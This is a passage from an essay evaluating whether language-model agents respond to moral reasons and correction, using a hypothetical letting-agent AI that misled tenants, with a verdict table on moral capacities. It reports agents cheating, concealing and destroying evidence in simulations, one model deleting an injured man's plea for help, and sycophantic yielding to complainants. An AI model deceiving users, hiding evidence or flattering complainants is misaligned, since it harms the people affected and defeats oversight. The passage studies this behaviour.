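Rosa, the letting agent's negotiator who wrongly told a tenant that his deposit was refundable, could help to test whether language-model agents respond to moral reasons and correction. Suppose the agency saves the tenant's complaint in Rosa's memory. The next week, another tenant asks whether she can end her lease early, and the agency would lose a tenant if Rosa answered truthfully. A third tenant complains that Rosa misled him, but he has misread his contract.

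If Rosa has grasped what was wrong, it should check the second tenant's contract and tell her the truth, and politely refuse to give in to the third. If it is imitating an apologetic employee, it may apologise fluently and change nothing. If training has taught it to please whoever is complaining, it should give in to the third tenant as readily as to the first. The agency would have to repeat the test with different wordings and with cases that don't resemble familiar stories about dishonest landlords. It should also remove any hint that someone is grading the answers.

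Researchers could also test the reasoning by deleting the thought that the tenant would lose money and seeing whether Rosa's decision changed. *Position* (2026) reviews how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI and reports that even studies that assess a model's justifications typically don't test whether the reasoning supports the decision.

### A verdict on each capacity

| Capacity | Verdict | Main evidence |
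|---|---|---|
| Can do wrong | Met | Agents cheat, conceal and destroy evidence in simulations |
| Attitudes about its own attitudes | Partly met | Some models revise a choice after reasoning about the stakes |
| Notices moral reasons | Met in written cases | Lists of relevant features survive irrelevant noise |
| Acts on moral reasons | Partly met | Choices follow the stakes, but also the wording, the pressure and signs of approval |
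| Ill will or lack of good will | Unknown | The same conduct could come from indifference or from playing a role |
| Takes up a complaint within a task | Partly met | Warnings reduce cheating, but much less once the system has approved it |
| Takes up a complaint for the future | Unknown | Tests of lasting correction are missing |

The verdict that the models have attitudes about their own attitudes is generous. Reconsidering whether to enter a false figure is a step towards judging one's own desires, but a model could reconsider the figure without ever assessing whether its desire for the bonus is too strong. An interpreter in Dennett's tradition would credit the models with some attitudes of this kind, though a stricter philosopher might not.

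Good will is harder to judge, because the concerns a model shows may depend on the role it is given. An agent that deletes an injured man's plea for help looks as ruthless as Tesber, the profit-seeking taxi, but the same model might have called an ambulance if it had been instructed to act as a nurse. To say what the model lacks, we would need to know which concerns persist across its roles.

The verdicts also don't reflect large differences between models. In one story, GPT-5.2 called for help in every run, while Grok 3 deleted the evidence every time. A threshold based on these capacities might therefore admit one language-model agent and exclude another. Newer models are already in use, and they may do better or worse.
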